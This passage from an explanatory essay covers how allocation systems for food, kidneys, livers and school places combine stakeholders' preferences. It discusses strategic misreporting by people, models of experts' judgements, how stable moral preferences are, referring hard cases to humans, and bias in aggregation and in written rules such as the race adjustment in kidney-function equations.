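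The third concern, collectivism, is about goals that no individual can pursue by stating a preference. San Francisco introduced its system in 2011 partly to create more diverse classrooms, and the school board voted in 2018 to replace it. Families' choices were segregated, so the schools would have remained segregated even if every child had gotten their first choice. Several parents said they valued diversity, but each could rank schools only for their own child. Learned models avoid part of this problem when their designers ask people how to treat others, as in the kidney survey.

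The interviews show how these problems arise but not how common they are. The researchers relied on volunteers and their contacts, and they acknowledge that marginalised families were missing from the San Francisco interviews in particular.

Robertson and colleagues also question the assumption that people have settled preferences before anyone measures them. In their view, people form preferences in a social setting and revise them over time, and working through comparisons can help them discover what they think. The Pittsburgh staff member stressed travel time when she compared charities but poverty when she wrote a rule, so there was no single set of priorities for the researchers to find. Whoever chooses the questions therefore helps form the preferences that the system later treats as hers.

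### Outsiders who tilt the result

People other than the designers can also influence an aggregate. Baum defines manipulation as any action that changes society's combined values in a direction the person acting prefers. The definition is deliberately broad and includes good things, such as teaching ethics, as well as hacking the software, deceiving its designers, and keeping opponents from taking part by telling them the wrong date for a vote. In a food programme, a large charity could urge all its employees to fill in the survey.

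Past violence can also skew an aggregate. Baum argues that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, they would make up a much larger share of the population of the Americas. He adds that they tend to value nonhumans and future generations more than other groups do. A system that counts everyone alive today therefore gives those values less weight, though its designers may not have intended this.

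Baum also imagines a country that builds a very powerful AI system and instructs it to follow the combined values of all living people. A rival country could then change the system's values by killing the first country's population. His evidence comes mostly from elections and other human institutions, since few AI systems that aggregate preferences exist and most are for research. For systems that allocate organs or food, biased recruitment is a more realistic threat than mass killing.

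If only the living count, killing people breaks no rule of aggregation, so any objection to it must come from elsewhere. Baum suggests three sources: a collective decision society has already made (such as a law against murder), an argument about who should count and how, or an ethical theory that doesn't depend on combining people's values. A designer who wants to protect a bottom-up system from manipulation may therefore need some top-down principles.

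### Answers meant to steer the model

Stakeholders can also influence a learned model by misreporting their preferences. Suppose a food programme fits a model to each of five people, and each model divides its weight between need and distance. The weights on need are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, which average 50%. If the fifth person answers every comparison as if only need mattered, their weight on need becomes 100% and the average rises to 56%. If the first person retaliates by answering as if only distance mattered, the average returns to 50%, but two of the five models no longer match the preferences of the people they were fitted to.

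Exaggeration can do more damage when weights can be any size, as in the Thurstone–Mosteller model. If someone's answers fit a weighted sum perfectly, the model has no best set of weights, because doubling them always improves the fit slightly. The software therefore needs an upper limit, and whoever sets it decides how far one person can pull the average by exaggerating.

Taking the median removes the incentive in the five-person example, since the median stays at 50% throughout. With several weights, the guarantee holds only if each person's ideal value for one weight doesn't depend on the others, but it often will. For example, someone might want a heavy weight on an area's poverty rate only if the model doesn't also count its average income.

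Letting each person's model vote separately is another safeguard, because exaggerated weights then earn no extra votes. People also have to answer before they know which cases will arise, so they can't tailor their answers to a particular rival as a voter in an ordinary election can. They can still easily introduce a simple bias, though. For example, the manager of a small pantry can favour small charities in every comparison and expect to benefit for years.

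Asking people about the objective gives them a new opportunity to misreport. In the example of the two pantries, South could claim an α of 0.45 instead of 0.2. The software would then give South some of the bread, until each share was worth about 6.4 points. South would gain 1.4 points by pretending to care more about equality.

Shirali and colleagues discuss two defences against misreporting. The first charges each participant for the loss their presence causes the others. This makes honest reporting each participant's best strategy, but it requires payments. Food banks could perhaps pay in shares, but a transplant system can't charge patients for organs. The second defence, for two participants, adapts a second-price auction and caps the dislike of inequality that anyone can report. It also requires payments, and it still leaves considerable room for misreporting. If the cap and a participant's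 true α are both 0.05, someone who values an item at 10 has no reason to report less than about 6.7 or more than about 14.9.

### Sharing control of each stage

If designers gain influence at every stage of a pipeline, one remedy is to let stakeholders decide at every stage. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI systems in general and matches each stage of development to a type of collective decision that voting theorists already study.

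| Stage | Question for stakeholders | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | What must the system achieve before anyone may use it? | A vote for a small set of measures, and the median of the thresholds people propose |
| Data | What mixture of sources should it learn from? | A rule that divides a whole into shares |
| Labels | What is the right label when annotators disagree? | A vote for one label, or a record of how opinion was divided |
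| Model | Which technical design is acceptable? | A vote among workable designs, or a veto for large enough groups |
| Values | Which principles should guide it? | A vote for a set of principles that represents different groups |
| Operation | Which sources and principles apply in use? | Rules that people agree in advance |

A bottom-up design would change the authorisation stage the most, because stakeholders could refuse to have the system at all. They can't do that in a survey where they only choose which patient or charity should come first.

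Technical stages are harder to share. Bachmann and colleagues warn that developers can easily cite technical requirements to dismiss public opinion, and they suggest that organisations with the relevant expertise could represent the public. They do not settle who the stakeholders are, but they would have a democratic process decide how much each group counts, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. Someone still has to choose the council, so Baum's circularity recurs in that choice, although a council that meets in public is easier to challenge than code.

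They also propose ways to test whether consultation has any effect. One is to run the same cases with and without one stakeholder's input and count how often taking part leaves that person worse off. Another is to compare the system's decisions with those it would make with no stakeholder input. Checking only that the system treats everyone alike is not enough, because a system that ignores everyone would pass.

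Designers could measure their own influence in much the same way. They would keep the stakeholders' answers fixed, change one design choice at a time, such as a feature or the division of votes, and count how many past decisions changed. Then they would keep the design fixed, replace some of the answers, and count again. If dropping one feature changed more deliveries than replacing half of the stakeholders, the designers would have good reason to put that feature to a vote.

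Robertson and colleagues suggest more practical help. Officials can improve the options themselves, offer people one-to-one support, involve them in setting collective goals, and shorten the list of options so that choosing takes less effort. But a shorter list also reduces choice. In the researchers' extreme example, every family gets a list of one school, so a lack of time or information no longer puts anyone at a disadvantage, but nobody has a choice. San Francisco's planned replacement is a compromise in which families choose within a zone drawn to reflect the city's diversity. The district consulted families on the zones, so they had some say in which options they would lose.

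Trials so far have covered only parts of the pipeline. In Pittsburgh, stakeholders had a say in the features, the models and the division of votes, but the researchers chose the voting rule. Bachmann and colleagues mention "alignment assemblies", public deliberations about AI that the Collective Intelligence Project has tested. They also cite Collective Constitutional AI, a process for drawing up a language model's principles from public input, but note that it offers no formal guarantee about how it combines people's views. Their third example is SCRUF-D, a recommender system in which software agents for different ideas of fairness vote on what to show each user. Experts in the field choose the agents, although Bachmann and colleagues suggest that each could represent a group of stakeholders instead.

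## Whether a model can stand in for experts in new cases

Even if stakeholders controlled every stage of a pipeline, a virtual democracy would fail them if their models voted differently than they would have. The main evidence that a model can represent someone in cases they never saw comes from psychology. Since the 1960s, researchers have compared experts with simple models of those experts, and the models have usually performed slightly better.

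### Models that outdo their own experts

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists about 861 psychiatric patients, each with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. The psychologists saw only the patients' scores on a personality questionnaire and rated each patient on a scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg then fitted a weighted sum of 11 questionnaire scores to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses, so each model was based only on its psychologist's ratings.

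He then compared both sets of ratings with the diagnoses using a correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The psychologists averaged 0.28 and their models averaged 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 did better than the psychologists they were based on.

The result also held for patients the models had not learned from. The models won 86% of the comparisons when Goldberg built them from half of the patients and tested them on the other half, and 72% when he built them from only a tenth.

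A formula that psychologists had developed in the 1960s explains how a copy can do better than the original:

expert's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- G is how closely the expert's weighted sum agrees with the best possible weighted sum.
- Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis.
- Rₛ is how consistently the expert follows their own weighted sum.
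- C is how far the expert's departures from that sum pick up something real that no weighted sum can capture.

The model follows its own weights perfectly, so its accuracy is G × Rₑ. In Goldberg's data, the averages were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08, which gives the model an accuracy of 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The expert's inconsistency reduces this to 0.24, and the second half of the formula adds back about 0.05. The psychologists had some insight that their models lacked, but they lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from that insight. Goldberg attributes the inconsistency to ordinary causes such as boredom, tiredness and distraction.

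*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes several similar results. In one study, psychology students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures, and every judge did worse than the model of that judge. The only published exception Dawes knew of involved 43 loan officers, who predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers were right about 74% of the firms and their models about 72%. But which did better depended on how the designer prepared the features. Some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them before fitting the models, 72% of the models beat their officers.

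Camerer (1981) concluded in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* that the gains from "bootstrapping", or replacing a judge with a model of that judge, are usually small. Pooling several experts worked better in Goldberg's data. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.33 for a model of that average. Averaging had already cancelled out individual lapses, so the model had little noise left to remove. If several experts have time to judge a case, asking them all may be better than modeling any one of them.

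### What changes without a right answer

Goldberg could check his models against diagnoses, and the predictions in the loan study could be checked against which firms went bankrupt. Someone who judges that a younger patient should get a kidney before an older one isn't predicting anything, so there may be no outcome to check. A model could still make that person's judgements more consistent, but nobody could measure whether that made them better.

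*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies and again found that models did better than people. The advantage was larger when the outcome was objective than when it was a test score or another person's opinion, but there was no clear evidence that the advantage depended on the field or on whether the judges were experts. Armstrong's *Judgmental Bootstrapping* recommends modelling experts when their judgements are unreliable but have some validity. It is easy to show that value judgements are unreliable, but people disagree about whether they are valid.

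A model can also predict an outcome well without representing anybody's priorities. Dawes compared several ways of predicting how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the professors', although he could calculate this for only 23 of the 111 students. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college had a correlation of 0.48, although it used no information about how the committee weighed these facts.

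Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for but poor at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the features they had recorded did. In moral choices, however, the dispute is often about how to combine the features, as it was with the weights in the lung score.

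A stand-in for a stakeholder therefore has to pass a different test from Goldberg's, which is whether it predicts what that person would decide. This test is hard to define because people don't always make the same decision when they see the same case twice.

### How often people reverse their own answers

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to choose between two kidney patients at a time, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, and six pairs came up in every session. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

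In the larger of the two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. They gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs, but only 86% to 88% of the time on three hard pairs. Only five people never reversed an answer on any of the six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason. When asked to confirm each choice, participants changed it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers (an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one of the hard pairs). Reversals were most common when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores.

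These reversals limit how accurate a model can be. If someone chooses patient A over patient B in 86% of sessions, a model that gives one answer per pair does best by always predicting A, and it will be right 86% of the time. If half of the test cases are that hard and the person makes the same choice 99% of the time in the other half, the model can be at most 92.5% accurate. The trained models in Pittsburgh got an average of 17% of participants' answers wrong, but without knowing how often those participants would have repeated their own answers, there is no way to tell how much of that error came from the models.

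A model can still predict a person better than the person's own last answer does. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give the same answer on two days only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), assuming the days are independent. A model that has learned the usual answer will match their answer on any given day 86% of the time. This is the advantage Goldberg found, measured here against the person's settled view instead of a diagnosis.

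But the model has to learn the usual answer from answers that vary. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. On average, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement arose because each model learned from at most 60 answers. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated a decision maker who followed a fixed rule perfectly, and models of that decision maker agreed on 89% of pairs. The gap of about nine points suggests that real people changed how they decided between sessions.

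Models of two different people agreed on about 73% of pairs, not far below 80%. But this comparison understates how much people differ, because the models of different people used all the sessions and so contained less noise.

The cases where people waver are also the most informative, because close calls show where one consideration starts to outweigh another. Everyone agrees about an easy pair, so it reveals little about anyone's weights. Asking the hard questions again on different days can reduce the effect of wavering. If each answer has an independent 86% chance of being the person's usual one, the majority of three answers will match it about 95% of the time.

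These participants were members of the public, mostly in the United States, with nothing at stake. Transplant doctors might be more consistent, although Goldberg's psychologists were professionals and still applied their own weights inconsistently.

### Thresholds, rules of thumb and changes of mind

Repeating questions can reduce random variation, but it can't correct a model whose form doesn't fit the way people think. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney and why. Ten treated some feature in a way that a single weight can't represent. Three cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many. Others counted waiting time only once it approached five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis typically live for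 five to ten years. Two said children counted only if the children or the patient were young, so the weight on one feature depended on another.

With a weighted sum, this kind of mistake may go unnoticed until an unusual case arrives. Suppose someone thinks that having any dependants, however many, is worth as much as 10 extra years of life. Software then fits a straight line to that person's scores for equal numbers of patients with zero, one and two dependants.

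| Dependants | Worth to the person, in years of life | Worth in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 |

The model is never wrong by more than five years for the kinds of patient it has learned from. But if one patient has five dependants and another has one but would gain 15 more years of life, the person would choose the second, while the model ranks the first higher because it values the four extra dependants at 20 years. Goldberg's new patients came from the same hospitals as the ones his models had learned from, so his tests provide little evidence about cases like this one.

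Keswani and colleagues also found that people simplified hard choices. Some ignored small differences, such as two years on the waiting list, some decided on a single feature, and others counted the points in each patient's favour. A weighted sum doesn't exactly describe any of these habits. But when the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that weighing the features was closest to their own, though they couldn't give exact weights. Some seemed to be describing the policy they would recommend rather than what they had just done. A designer could reasonably argue that a weighted sum better represents the policy participants want than their shortcuts do.

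Four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of some of their decisions, and some of them said that more information about the patients might change their choices.

A model that treats a change of mind as noise will average the old view with the new one. Boerstler and colleagues' measure of stability doesn't distinguish a change of mind from noise. Someone who chose A in the first five sessions and B in the last five would be 50% stable, and so would someone who alternated. The first person has probably changed their mind, so a designer should give more weight to their later answers. The second may be indifferent, in which case both answers represent them equally well. Boerstler and colleagues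 add that the patients are not indifferent, so a designer still needs a defensible way to choose between the patients.

Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, and none of the participants took part as a transplant expert. But the interviews show that a model can predict someone's choices well in ordinary cases and still be wrong about their reasons.

### Learning how criteria become a score

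A model can take forms other than a weighted sum. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) study settings in which people rate several criteria and then give an overall score. They assume only that a better rating on one criterion never lowers the overall score, which allows for thresholds and for criteria that matter more in combination. They prove that when people's judgements follow such patterns, a weighted sum can in the worst case be about as inaccurate as guessing.

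The method fits a non-decreasing function to the scores, with a penalty for departing from a weighted sum. It sets the size of the penalty by testing different values on held-out data. If a weighted sum describes people's judgments well, the fitted function stays close to that sum.

On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, the method removed up to 69% of the error in a weighted sum that a better model could eliminate. But the improvement was modest compared with the noise in the ratings. A more flexible model can describe people's reasoning more accurately and still predict their next answer only slightly better.

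Kitch and Shah also analysed reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference whose reviewers rate each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation before giving an overall score. Contribution was the best predictor of that score. They then calculated the overall score that each reviewer's ratings would have implied under the typical reviewer's priorities. In a simplified model of the conference, using those priorities for everyone would have changed nearly 16% of accept-or-reject decisions.

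They present the difference as a bias to correct, since whether a paper is accepted shouldn't depend on which reviewers it gets. But a reviewer who cares unusually about soundness may have good reasons. Virtual democracy would keep that reviewer's priorities and count them as one vote.

The assumption that more is always better doesn't suit every feature. Boerstler and colleagues described patients on a scale from underweight to very morbidly obese, where the healthiest value is between the two ends. A designer would have to recode such a feature before applying the assumption. The assumption also provides little guidance outside the range of the data. For a patient with five dependants, it implies only that five dependants count for at least as much as two.

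### Combining judges, and simulating them

A designer with several judges or models can combine them by a fixed rule, such as the average, or learn how much to rely on each. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on 2,000 answers written by language models. Ten judges, also language models, each scored the answers on one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. The paper measures success by R², the share of the variation in the target scores that a method accounts for.

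| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Average of the ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Sum of a separate curve for each judge | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

As in Goldberg's study, pooling helped a lot. Learning added another 0.08, and more than half of that came from ordinary linear regression. The method with separate curves did almost as well as the neural network, and people can inspect its curves.

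The title refers to human preferences, but the target scores came from a language model that played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. For each answer, the researchers used one randomly chosen character's score. When they used the average of all 14, the method with separate curves reached 0.695, so much of the original shortfall came from disagreement between the characters. Models fitted to one character at a time ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student, so an overall figure can hide how poorly a system represents some of the people it is supposed to serve.

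Learned combination also requires target scores to learn from. A hospital could use it to predict which transplants will succeed, because the results will eventually be known. No such results exist for a panel of doctors who disagree about fairness, and designers who supply the target scores themselves have already decided whose view is correct.

Using language models as characters suggests a cheaper kind of virtual democracy, in which a model reads about a stakeholder and answers for them. Sprejer and colleagues' results cannot support this, because their targets did not include any real person's answers. Kitch and Shah compared language models with human reviewers of scientific papers and found that GPT-4o turned criteria into overall scores more consistently than Llama 3.1 70B, and more as people did. Both models are now old, and Kitch and Shah compared them with reviewers as a group,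 so the results don't show how well either could represent a particular reviewer.

In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, models of two different people agreed on roughly three-quarters of the kidney pairs. A language model that agreed with a particular doctor three-quarters of the time on similar cases might therefore reflect only what most people think. A fair test would compare how often the language model matches the doctor's answers with how often a model of a different doctor does, and with how often the doctor gives the same answers on another day.

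### Written rules in the same cases

Unfamiliar cases are also difficult for written rules. Keswani and colleagues doubt that rules would solve the problems they found with weighted sums, because covering every moral situation might take too many rules to manage, and each person would need a different set. But the two kinds of design fail in different ways, which the table compares for new events in a food programme.

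| What is new | Logical rules | Point score | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A type of food that nobody listed | No rule applies | No points for food type, or an error | A score based on the other features |
| Two priorities that conflict | No answer, unless the rules rank them | The written weights decide | The learned weights decide |
| A value far outside the usual range | The same answer as for any value past the threshold | The formula continues | The learned pattern continues or levels off |
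| A fact that nobody records | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Only the logical rules fail visibly, and only in the first two rows. If chilled food arrives and the rules mention only frozen and dry food, the software can stop and alert a dispatcher. A learned model that records whether food is frozen will treat chilled food as not frozen and choose a charity as usual. Its choice may be sensible, but the dispatcher gets no warning that the case is new.

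Logical rules can also lose this advantage, because many rule sets end with a default, such as "otherwise, choose the nearest charity", that gives an answer in every case the other rules don't cover. A point score behaves much like a learned model, except that people can read its formula in advance. For example, anyone who saw a rule giving five points per dependant could ask whether a patient with five dependants should get 25 points.

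A doubtful answer can be better than a visible gap when there is little time to fill the gap. A dispatcher can decide about chilled food in a few minutes, but a transplant team that has to convene a committee at night may lose the organ. The last row is the hardest problem for both designs. If a charity's freezer broke down this morning and the record still lists it as working, both designs will send frozen food there, and only someone who knows about the freezer can prevent it.

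### Referring cases back to people

A learned model can also fail visibly if its designers let it abstain. The simplest method uses the probabilities that a random utility model already produces, and refers a case to people when the top two options have nearly equal probabilities. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, a model correctly predicts a dispatcher's choice in 95% of the 80 clearest and 60% of the other 20. It makes 12 mistakes if it decides every case, but four if it refers the 20 close ones.

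This method flags close cases but can miss unfamiliar ones. Suppose the first patient in the kidney example has eight dependants instead of five. The straight line now puts that patient ahead by 20 years, so the case looks clear, although the person the model represents would still choose the other patient. Designers therefore also need to check whether a case resembles the ones the model learned from. They could refer cases where a patient has more dependants than any patient in the survey, or where ordinary values are combined in an unusual way.

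Designers could also fit several kinds of model to the same answers and refer a case to the experts when the models disagree. A weighted sum and a model with a threshold might make nearly identical predictions for patients with up to two dependants and opposite ones for a patient with eight. This check would work only if at least one model had roughly the right form, and it cannot detect a fact that all of them leave out.

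Most of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed would probably welcome such referrals. Thirteen of the 20 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted cautious use with substantial human oversight. Several said a person should always make the final decision, which goes further than referring only the difficult cases.

People are also least reliable on close calls. If the system sends one to a single doctor, the answer may depend on the day. Asking several people separately would be safer, since pooling removed much of the noise in Goldberg's study. Asking for reasons may also help, because some participants changed their minds while explaining themselves. People can also look for missing information, by phoning the charity about its freezer or asking the hospital how old a patient's children are.

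The experts' answers can then be added to the training data, which widens the range of cases the model is trained on. Designers should hold some answers back for testing, because a model's record on easy cases doesn't show whether it can take over the hard ones. They also need a plan for when no expert is available. A self-driving car whose brakes have failed can't refer the decision to anyone, so its designers must either accept the model's doubtful answer or write a default in advance.

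## Bias and the cost of gathering preferences

An allocation system is biased when it consistently gives some people less than its purpose justifies. Bias can enter a top-down system through what its designers wrote, and a bottom-up system through who answered, what they answered or how the software combined the answers. Cost can also lead to bias, because the people who are cheapest to ask are rarely typical of those the decisions will affect.

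| Design | How bias enters | How people find it | How designers remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Unequal budgets, priorities or time to take part | Comparing what different groups receive | Changing the budgets or priorities, or helping people take part |
| Written rule | A condition, weight or formula that works against a group | Reading the rule, testing it on example cases, comparing results by group | Amending the rule and compensating the people it held back |
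| Model of stated preferences | A skewed sample, a shared prejudice, a missing feature or the method of combining answers | Comparing the sample with the population, and counting whose preferences win | Recruiting other people, reweighting answers or changing how the system combines them |
| Model of past decisions | Old prejudices and old constraints | Comparing decisions on cases that differ in one respect | Correcting the data, or adding a written rule |

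### Who answered the Moral Machine

A very large sample can still be skewed. The Moral Machine voting system learned from 1.3 million people, all of whom had chosen to visit a website about self-driving cars. Edmond Awad and colleagues, who created the site, reported in 2018 that most of its users were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. People without internet access could not answer.

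One of the strongest preferences in the data was for sparing younger people over older ones, and few of the respondents were old. The skew may not have created that preference, because when Awad and colleagues divided the respondents by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, all the groups shared the main preferences, though some held them more strongly than others. The comparison could not include people who never visited the site.

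A better sample would not have helped if the preference was unacceptable. In 2017, a German government ethics commission concluded that cars must not choose between potential victims based on personal features such as age. A designer who agrees has to use a written rule to exclude age from the decision, whatever respondents prefer.

### What a model copies from past decisions

A model trained on past decisions reproduces the prejudices and shortcuts of the people who made them, and the limits they worked under. The Pittsburgh dispatchers, for example, often chose whichever charity was convenient, so a model trained on their records would have treated convenience as a priority.

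In an early example from the 1970s, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London began writing a program to imitate the selectors who chose which applicants to interview, and he adjusted it until it agreed with them at least 90% of the time. Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson reported in the *British Medical Journal* in 1988 that the program gave lower scores to women and to applicants with non-European names, and that as many as 60 people a year may have lost an interview because of it. The Commission for Racial Equality investigated after two doctors at the school raised the alarm. The selectors had presumably shown the same bias for years, but the program expressed it in numbers that investigators could read.

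Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues suggest that training on the decisions of several transplant committees could reduce the effect of any one committee's biases. This would work for biases that differ between committees, but not for one that they share. It also can't reveal bias that arises before a case reaches a committee. If doctors refer fewer poor patients for transplants, the patients who weren't referred are missing from the records, and even a model that copied every committee perfectly would never consider them.

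### When averaging silences a minority

Even a perfect sample does not settle how to combine the answers. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines the step in the Moral Machine voting system that averages everyone's weights.

Suppose the stakeholders in a food programme disagree only about whether to favour large charities: 60% put a weight of +1 on size and 40% put a weight of −1 on it. The average weight is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2. Although this lies between the two groups' weights, the majority wins every decision between charities that differ only in size, because any positive weight, whether +0.2 or +1, favours the larger one.

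With more features, the minority wins some of the disputes. Feffer and colleagues represent each group's weights as an arrow of length 1 and measure the groups' disagreement by the angle between the arrows. The groups agree about every case at 0° and about none at 180°. The average is a third arrow between the two. If differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, the minority's share of the disputed cases is the angle between the majority's arrow and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. For a minority of 40%, the minority's shares are as follows.

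| Angle between the groups | Angle from the majority to the average | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 23.4° | 39% |
| 90° | 33.7° | 37% |
| 120° | 40.9° | 34% |
| 150° | 38.3° | 26% |
| 170° | 18.6° | 11% |
| 180° | 0° | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its 40% share, and it wins least when the groups disagree most, which is when a fair method of combining their views matters most.

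Dishonest answers can add further bias. Suppose that 60% of stakeholders care only about how long a kidney patient would survive, and 40% care only about how long the patient has waited. Honest answers average to weights of 0.6 on survival and 0.4 on waiting. But the majority could answer as if it put a weight of 0.75 on survival and −0.67 on waiting, as though it preferred patients who have waited less. The majority's contribution of 0.6 × (−0.67) then cancels the minority's 0.4 × 1, and waiting time drops out of the model. The minority can't improve its position by changing its own answers.

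Feffer and colleagues prove that this is general. Whenever neither of the two groups can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. When the groups are close in size and almost opposed, one group or the other can always gain by changing its answers.

The proof assumes that members of each group have identical preferences and that people can report their weights directly. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members need not coordinate if they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Few survey respondents know either. The result for honest answers is more worrying in practice because it doesn't depend on anyone manipulating their answers.

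The obvious alternatives also have faults. Taking the median of each weight protects against lying in this setting, but with a 60% majority the median is always the majority's weight, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. Using one randomly chosen person's weights would give the minority 40% of the decisions on average, but the outcome would depend heavily on chance.

### Sharing out a series of decisions

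Majority rule in an automated system could let the same 60% of people win thousands of votes in a row, which is harder to defend than their winning a single vote. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) proposes voting rules that treat the decisions as a series. They are meant to ensure that a group making up 40% of the voters, whose members always agree with one another, approves of at least about 40% of the decisions.

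One of these rules adapts a method that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén published in the 1890s. Every decision carries a load of 1, which the voters who approve of it share. At each step, the rule picks the option whose supporters would end up with the smallest load. Suppose three voters always want one kind of charity and two always want another.

| Decision | Total paid by each majority voter if they win | Total paid by each minority voter if they win | Winner |
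|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Majority |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | Minority |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | Majority |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie, settled here for the majority |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.00 | Minority |

After five decisions, the majority has won three and the minority two, in proportion to their sizes. The rule doesn't need a list of groups in advance or a forecast of later decisions.

Chandak and colleagues tested several such rules on Moral Machine data. Thirteen answers are too few to model one person accurately, so they fitted one model to each of the 197 countries with more than 100 answers and treated each country as a voter. They also fitted a single combined model to an equal number of answers from every country. They then made 100 decisions, each with 100 options, and counted each country as approving the option its model ranked highest.

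The combined model chose the same option as a simple count of approvals in 84% of the decisions. Although every country contributed an equal sample, the combined model mostly followed the largest bloc rather than blending the countries' views. The proportional rules spread approval much more evenly, and countries near the bottom (at the 25th percentile) approved of more decisions than under the combined model.

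The experiment was small, and Chandak and colleagues deliberately generated options that the countries disagreed about, because countries' preferences among ordinary random options tend to be very similar. Giving each country one vote also protects nationalities that are minorities in the world as a whole, but not minorities within a country. In a separate test on real ballots from American elections, one proportional rule made voters' satisfaction more equal while barely lowering the average.

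Under proportional rules, the outcome of each decision depends on who won the earlier ones, so two patients with identical records could get different answers a week apart. This undermines the main attraction of a written rule, which is that it treats such patients alike. Proportional rules also can't be strategyproof, and the order in which cases arrive can affect the result. They are better suited to food deliveries, where a charity that loses today has another chance tomorrow, than to organ allocation.

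### The race adjustment in kidney function

Written rules can stay biased for decades even when anyone can read them. Laboratories use creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. Researchers derived the standard equations from patients whose kidney function they had measured directly. At the same measured function, Black participants had more creatinine on average, so the researchers added a factor that raised the estimate for anyone recorded as Black. The increase was about 20% in an equation published in 1999 and 16% in its 2009 successor.

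In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. Suppose a patient's estimate was 18 before the adjustment. If the patient was Black, the 2009 equation raised it to 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so the patient didn't yet qualify. A white patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result qualified at once.

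The change came in stages:

- In September 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race.
- In June 2022, OPTN's board voted to prohibit transplant hospitals from using race-based estimates, and the ban took effect on 27 July.
- From January 2023, hospitals had a year to identify Black patients whom the old equations had delayed and to apply for the missing waiting time.

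The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 Black patients had gained an average of about two years of waiting time, and that over 2,800 of them had since received a transplant.

The factor was a statistical estimate inside a written rule, so learning from data and writing rules both contributed to the harm. In 2021, Lesley Inker and colleagues published a new equation without the factor and reported that it slightly underestimated kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimated it in everyone else. The choice of equation is partly a choice about who bears the error, and an underestimate improves a patient's access to a transplant.

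### The liver score in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom's liver score has a subtler bias, caused by the period over which its designers measured benefit. In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ allocation there, began to offer many livers to named patients across the country instead of letting local hospitals choose the recipients. Patients in immediate danger still come first. Software ranks most of the others by a Transplant Benefit Score, which uses 21 characteristics of the patient and 7 of the donor to predict how much longer the patient would live with the liver than without it.

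There were good reasons for this choice. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared ranking patients by need, by expected survival after a transplant and by the difference the transplant would make. Ranking by the difference reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most years of life. Patient groups accept that fewer people have died waiting since the scheme began.

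But the score counts only the first five years after a transplant, because the designers lacked longer-term data. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven charities to an official review of the scheme, objects that this understates the benefit to younger people.

| Patient | Survival without a transplant | Survival with one | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
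| Aged 30 | 3 years | 30 years | 27 years | 2 years |
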